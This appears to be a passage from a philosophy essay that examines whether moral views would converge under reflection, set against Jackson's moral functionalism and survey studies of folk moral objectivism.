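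His account also explains how translators can recognize a moral word among people whose morals they reject. If a foreign word guides blame, guilt and action as "wrong" does in English, translators have a strong reason to translate it as "wrong", unless people apply it to wildly different acts. The same test can distinguish a person's concepts from the words he uses. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn says he has done "wrong", but readers can tell that he did what he felt was right, although nobody in his community would have called it that. A researcher who had only Huck's sentences would learn how his neighbours used "wrong" but not what Huck himself thought.

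Robinson says that Jackson cannot use this solution, because it does not show that people who share the consequences are referring to the same property. The solution would also be awkward for Jackson, who opposes non-cognitivism, because Robinson describes his own view as a hybrid in which moral judgments partly describe acts and partly express motives.

### One purpose and two ways to serve it

Another reply to Moral Twin Earth would, if it worked, preserve a single subject matter for moral words on both planets. Earth's property and Twin Earth's may be two ways of doing the same job, such as satisfying important human needs, and moral words on both planets may refer to doing that job. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) compares this to nutrition. Before European ships crossed the oceans, people in the Americas lived on foods such as potatoes, maize and game, while people in Southeast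 Asia lived on rice, fish and greens, but both diets could meet the same nutritional needs.

The paper argues that this reply creates a new problem. If one moral code meets human needs better than the other, the two peoples share a standard, and one is closer to it. But two very different codes might meet those needs equally well, as two diets can. Both peoples would then be right by the shared standard, just as both would be right if morality were relative. Defenders of the reply could deny that several codes do equally well, but they would need evidence about what people need and which codes provide it. The paper finds very little substantive work on this.

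The problem is especially clear in the argument about charity. Suppose that a code requiring charity and a code leaving it optional both satisfy human needs perfectly. Earthlings and Twin Earthlings are then talking about the same property, but that property does not settle whether giving to charity is obligatory, which is the question they were arguing about.

### When a theory of meaning removes the disagreement

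Most of these replies are meant to show that people with different moral theories can still disagree. Dogramaci would prefer that they did not disagree, because their disagreement seems to threaten everyone's moral knowledge. If ten communities have incompatible moral views and none has better evidence than the others, each has at best a one-in-ten chance of being right, a situation he calls a moral lottery. Philosophers such as J. L. Mackie, Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street have used actual or possible moral diversity to argue for an error theory or for relativism.

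Dogramaci replies that nobody can assume the disagreement is real without a theory of what determines the content of people's beliefs. On one influential approach, the correct interpretation of someone's beliefs is, within certain limits, the one that makes the most of them true. If an Aztec priest calls removing the heart "permissible" and an Egyptian priest denies that it is, this approach favours interpreting them as using different concepts, so that both are right.

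Harman and Street also want to count people's moral beliefs as mostly true, but they do it by making moral claims partly about someone's moral code or attitudes, so that an act is right only relative to these. This commits Street to saying that a perfectly consistent Caligula, the cruel Roman emperor, has no reason to stop torturing people. Dogramaci proposes instead that a community's moral code determines which concept its words express but is not part of what they describe. When English speakers say that Caligula has a reason to stop, they are talking about Caligula and his victims, not about codes, and what they say is true whatever Caligula thinks.

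Other philosophers interpret people in the way that makes them as rational as possible, not as correct as possible. Robbie Williams argues that this approach preserves disagreement. He imagines Sally, who reasons carefully but arrives at a false moral theory, utilitarianism. Because she blames people for what she calls "wrong", and because her mistake is reasonable, she shares our concept of wrongness and misapplies it. Suzy goes straight from "this did not maximize happiness" to "this was wrong", without relying on any theory. Williams accepts that it is indeterminate whether Suzy shares our concept, but considers her a strange case. Dogramaci thinks most people are more like Suzy. Someone who sees a pork chop and thinks it is fine to eat has not deduced this from a moral theory. If Dogramaci is right, this approach does not guarantee disagreement either.

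Moral functionalists who accept relative reference could borrow Dogramaci's distinction, though he does not defend moral functionalism himself, since he denies that moral words have definitions in non-moral terms. The city woman who says that the widow should lend her field to the landless family would then mean just that, not that lending it is right by city standards.

The drawback is that some abhorrent claims may be true as their speakers mean them. Dogramaci limits this by assigning concepts to whole communities over long periods, so that a racist congressman cannot make himself right by using "wrong" in his own way. This limit is only as clear as the boundaries between communities, which he admits are hard to specify. The students and poorer adults in Philadelphia who disagreed about the family that ate its dog may both be right if they belong to different communities, but at least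 one side is mistaken if they belong to the same one. Their survey answers don't show which is the case.

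## Whether reflection would bring moral views together

Jackson could say that the students and the poorer adults in Philadelphia mean the same thing by "wrong", because they would agree about the family that ate its dog once they had reached mature folk morality. This is the moral functionalist's main defence against the evidence of moral variation. It depends on the claim that people's moral views would converge if they reflected for long enough. It also requires that people today are already committed to convergence, because that commitment is what would let a future theory fix what their words mean now.

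### Disagreements that might survive reflection

*Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) reviews several explanations from philosophers who expect moral views to converge for why this has not happened yet. People may apply the same principle in different circumstances. For example, a starving society and a rich one might both permit killing only in extreme circumstances, but only the starving one would allow infanticide. People may also have the facts wrong, reason badly or favour their own interests. A few moral questions may be too hard for anyone to answer, or have no definite answer.

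John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that some disagreements would survive even if people corrected all these faults. One of their main examples came from surveys by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen in the United States. White Southerners were more likely than white Northerners to call a man's violent response to an insult "extremely justified", and to disapprove of a man who did not respond. Nisbett and Cohen also tested employers' responses to two fictitious job applicants. One had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and the other had stolen a car when his family desperately needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated them alike.

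Doris and Plakias saw no sign that either group was irrational or misinformed. Southerners gain nothing financially from being quick to fight, and both groups seem to agree about what counts as an insult. But Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, doubted that the surveys revealed a disagreement about whether violence is permissible, since Southerners may just be readier to forgive it. Their criticism seems fair, especially of the evidence about employers, because a manager can sympathize with a man who killed someone in a brawl and still think he did wrong.

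In Doris and Plakias's other example, a murder takes place in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The authorities know that people will riot, and many will die, unless someone is punished at once. They do not know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. American students of European descent tended to say that this was wrong, while Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups did not differ significantly on factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering. However, these results are unpublished, and a few factual questions could easily miss a relevant belief, such as how likely the townspeople are to discover the truth.

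Fitzpatrick suggests that both groups value individual liberty and communal harmony but trade them off differently. He thinks such a disagreement is arguably less of a problem for moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. It is still a problem for moral functionalists, because different properties can fit "right" in communities that share their values, as in the three villages that disagreed about the widow's field.

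Fitzpatrick's main reply is that the people in these studies had not reflected. Psychologists have found that most moral judgments are quick and automatic. Many people, for instance, condemn consensual sex between siblings but cannot give a principle that explains why. Their first reactions may be a poor guide to what they would think after careful reflection. This is a good reason not to treat survey answers as proof of permanent disagreement, but it is not evidence that reflection would end it. And if reflection rarely influences people's moral judgments, mature folk morality may differ greatly from anything they will ever believe.

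### Philosophers as a test case

Leiter thinks the history of moral philosophy is better evidence against convergence than any survey of the public. Professional philosophers spend years examining moral arguments, so they come closer than most people to ideal conditions for reflection, yet they still disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, roughly a third of respondents favoured each of the three main ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which emphasizes duties; and virtue ethics, which emphasizes good character.

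Despite this disagreement, a consequentialist and a deontologist can both condemn theft and cruelty. Philosophers also rarely publish papers about questions on which they all agree, and they have professional reasons to defend unusual positions. But the survey is still awkward for Jackson because the theories differ on what makes an act right, and that question is close to the question of which property fills the role of "right". Cultural differences are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, since many of these philosophers work in the same departments and have read the same books.

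A more direct test would be to have people from several societies discuss the same cases. Researchers could ask American and Chinese participants for their verdicts on the framed man, confirm that they agreed about the facts, and ask again after several long discussions. If the two groups' verdicts moved closer together and stayed closer after the participants went home, Jackson's hope would look more reasonable. Researchers would also have to check that people had changed their minds because of the arguments rather than to be polite. A few weeks of discussion would still fall far short of the debate Jackson imagines.

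### Whether people expect to agree

Jackson infers that "some sort of objectivism" is part of folk morality from the fact that people bother to argue about morality. Stich and Weinberg replied by pointing to their relativist students. Psychologists have since studied the matter more systematically.

Most of these studies measure whether people think moral claims are objectively true, which is not quite the same as whether they expect everyone to come to agree. A religious woman might believe there is one truth about abortion that unbelievers will never accept. Someone who thinks people invented morality might still expect everyone to settle on the same one eventually. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence about Jackson's claim.

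Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked 76 people, nearly all of them Princeton undergraduates, how far they agreed with various statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). They also asked whether there could be a correct answer as to whether each statement was true. These are the results for seven of the moral statements:

| Subject of the statement | Average agreement | Said there could be a correct answer |
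| --- | --- | --- |
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 5.29 | 83% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam is wrong | 5.63 | 83% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 5.62 | 79% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 5.43 | 51% |
| Stem cell research is permissible | 4.84 | 24% |
| Abortion is permissible | 4.03 | 22% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 4.38 | 17% |

Only nine of the 76 participants gave the same response for all eight moral statements in the experiment when asked whether there was a correct answer. Most thought there was a correct answer about robbery, which hardly anyone defends, but not about abortion or assisted death. This is nearly the opposite of what Jackson needs, since his claim is about how people regard moral disagreements.

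Goodwin and Darley then told participants that someone else had disagreed with them about two moral statements on which they had expressed a strong view. They counted a response as fully objective if the participant had said that there could be a correct answer and now said that one of the two people was mistaken. Of 152 responses, 107 (70%) were fully objective. In an earlier experiment, which asked 50 students whether each statement was true, false or an opinion, 50 of 100 responses were fully objective. These totals probably overstate how objective people think morality is in general, because participants responded only to statements they felt strongly about.

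People also seem to treat a moral claim as more objective when they think others accept it. *Aspects of Folk Morality* (Sarkissian, 2016) describes an experiment in which Goodwin and Darley gave participants invented figures about their classmates' opinions. Participants considered a moral claim more objective when the figures showed more agreement about it. This reverses the order Jackson describes, because apparent agreement came first and made people more inclined to think there was a fact to agree about.

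The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2015), Beebe, Qiaoan and colleagues found that Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants differed very little in which moral statements they treated as objective. Across the three groups combined, the answers depended on how strongly participants felt about an issue, how much their society agreed about it, and how old they were. If these societies share a view about the status of moral claims, it seems to be that some are objective and others are not.

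The effect of age weakens Stich and Weinberg's point about their students. Beebe and Sackris (2016), in *Moral Objectivism Across the Lifespan*, found that younger people attributed less objectivity to moral statements than older people did. According to Sarkissian, an earlier version of their work found that people aged 17 to 29 gave less objectivist answers than either younger teenagers or people over 30. Undergraduates are therefore a poor guide to how many adults are relativists. The same applies to Goodwin and Darley's participants, so their figures for objectivism may be too low for the whole population.

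### When the other person comes from far away

Someone in New York and someone in Sydney can disagree about whether January is a winter month and both be right. If researchers asked only about a disagreement between two New Yorkers, people would say that one of them had to be wrong, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that people think seasons are the same everywhere. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, which reported six studies in 2011, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that earlier research on morality had made this mistake.

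Researchers asked 223 students in New York about a man who kills his youngest child because the child is unattractive, and another who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. Average agreement was 5.4 when the other person was a fellow student, 4.4 when he belonged to an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, and 3.2 when he was an alien who cared only about making pentagons. The pattern was similar, though weaker, among 151 students in Singapore.

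Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and got averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. But participants also doubted whether the tribesman and the alien had understood the acts. For instance, they were less likely to assume that the alien knew the victim did not want to be stabbed. Someone who thinks the alien is picturing a willing victim can say that neither judge is mistaken without being a relativist. These doubts did not fully account for the results, since the averages still differed after Sousa and colleagues allowed for the two assumptions they had measured in all three conditions.

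In a second study, Sousa and colleagues specified that the child was healthy and that the passer-by was innocent and unwilling. Participants could answer that only the person who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were correct, or that there was no truth of the matter. When both judges were American, 82% of participants chose the first answer, compared with 74% when one judge was from the Amazon and just over half when one was an alien. Most people therefore seem to think that a blatantly unjust act is wrong even if a distant culture disagrees. But hardly any real society approves of stabbing strangers to test a knife. Jackson's argument depends on people expecting moral views to converge on questions that divide real societies, and those are the questions on which Goodwin and Darley's participants most often denied that there was a correct answer.

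### What the answers measure

In *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) doubt that most of these studies measure what they are supposed to. A cultural relativist who thinks that "wrong" means "condemned by my culture" should agree that a fellow student who defends robbery is mistaken, because they share a culture that condemns robbery. Goodwin and Darley would have counted that answer towards objectivism. Participants may also have no opinion about whether morality is objective and choose whichever answer sounds most reasonable.

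In their own study, Pölzler and Wright offered participants a wider range of positions, including that moral truth depends on the individual, on culture or on God, and that there is no moral truth. Participants rejected objectivism in 87% of their answers to abstract questions and 92% of their answers about concrete cases. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that they may have inflated these figures by offering many more non-objectivist options than objectivist ones. Objectivist answers ranged from 8% in their study to 82% in one of Sousa's conditions, so the percentages clearly depend heavily on the cases and the answers offered.

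Even some relativists could expect moral views to converge. Quintelier, De Smet and Fessler (2013), in *The moral universalism-relativism debate*, distinguish relativism about the person who acts from relativism about the person who judges. Suppose Susan accepts abortion, Helen believes it is wrong, and each has one. If the morality of an act depends on the values of the person who does it, Susan's abortion was permissible and Helen's was not, and everyone who judges the two cases should say so. If it depends on the values of the person judging, two people can reach opposite verdicts on Susan's abortion and both be right. Only the second kind of relativism conflicts with Jackson's claim, so a student who says morality is relative may not be disagreeing with him.

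Jackson could also reply that even students who call themselves relativists argue about morality. But a student who argues with her roommate about abortion may want to win a vote, defend her reputation or persuade just the roommate, without supposing that everyone in the world would agree after enough debate.

### Disputed standards of reflection

Even if people's moral views converged after a few centuries, the reason might be that one culture had conquered the others and suppressed their moral traditions. Robinson notes that Jackson sometimes writes about how folk morality will evolve, sometimes about how it would, and sometimes about how it should. If the actual result could be bogus, only how it should evolve matters, and Jackson has to say which standards separate good reflection from bad and show that people today accept them.

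Jackson's description of good reflection, adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together, can lead to different results. Imagine two men in the village that has rules about ancestral custom. Both believe three things:

1. Breaking an ancestral custom is always wrong.
2. An act that hurts nobody is never wrong.
3. Mending a roof on a forbidden day breaks a custom but hurts nobody.

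They notice that these claims cannot all be true. One man is surer of the first claim and gives up the second, and the other does the reverse. Both now have consistent views, and both sensibly gave up the belief they were less sure of. More reflection of the same kind need not bring them together. They could argue about which claim deserves more confidence, but that would largely repeat their argument about the roof.

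People may also disagree about who should take part in the debate and in what state of mind. The forest villagers, for example, might insist on asking their elders. Jackson's account of value does not settle this, because it relies on what it is rational to desire, which Robinson thinks is equally open to dispute. Fitzpatrick notes a related difficulty in describing ideal conditions for reflection. If the conditions are too demanding, no human could meet them, but weaker conditions make it more likely that disagreement would persist.

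Even if moral views converged completely, that might not show what moral words mean now. Suppose the villagers' descendants all decide that breaking a harmless custom is fine. They might have discovered what "wrong" referred to all along, or they might have started using the word for something else. Robinson argues that every difference between their circumstances and ours is a reason to doubt that their theory fixes what our words mean. This problem arises even if there is only one future community, so it does not depend on his dilemma about rival ones. Jackson answers that people are already committed to the results of critical reflection, but the surveys suggest that this commitment is patchy at best.

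### Inferring a reflected theory from text

Web text mostly records what people think before any such debate, but it also contains parts of the debate. For example, a woman explains why she stopped eating meat, or commenters on an advice forum convince a man that he owes his sister an apology. Researchers could collect exchanges in which people changed their minds and study which arguments persuaded them. Such a study would provide better evidence about mature folk morality than a count of current opinions.

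But people also change their minds because of ridicule, propaganda or a wish to fit in. To exclude those cases, researchers would need a standard of good reflection, and web text contains many different standards. Some writers appeal to scripture, others to consistency, personal experience or the advice of elders. Choosing the most common one would again favour the communities that write the most.

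Suppose two research teams work from the same text. One treats the belief that ancestors punish people who break customs as a factual error, and removes every moral view that depends on it. The other keeps respect for ancestors as a moral commitment that could survive without that belief. The teams could agree about what everyone had written and still infer different mature moralities, in which "wrong" refers to different properties. If they asked a language model to predict where the debate would end, its prediction would also depend on what it classified as a mistake and what it classified as a value.
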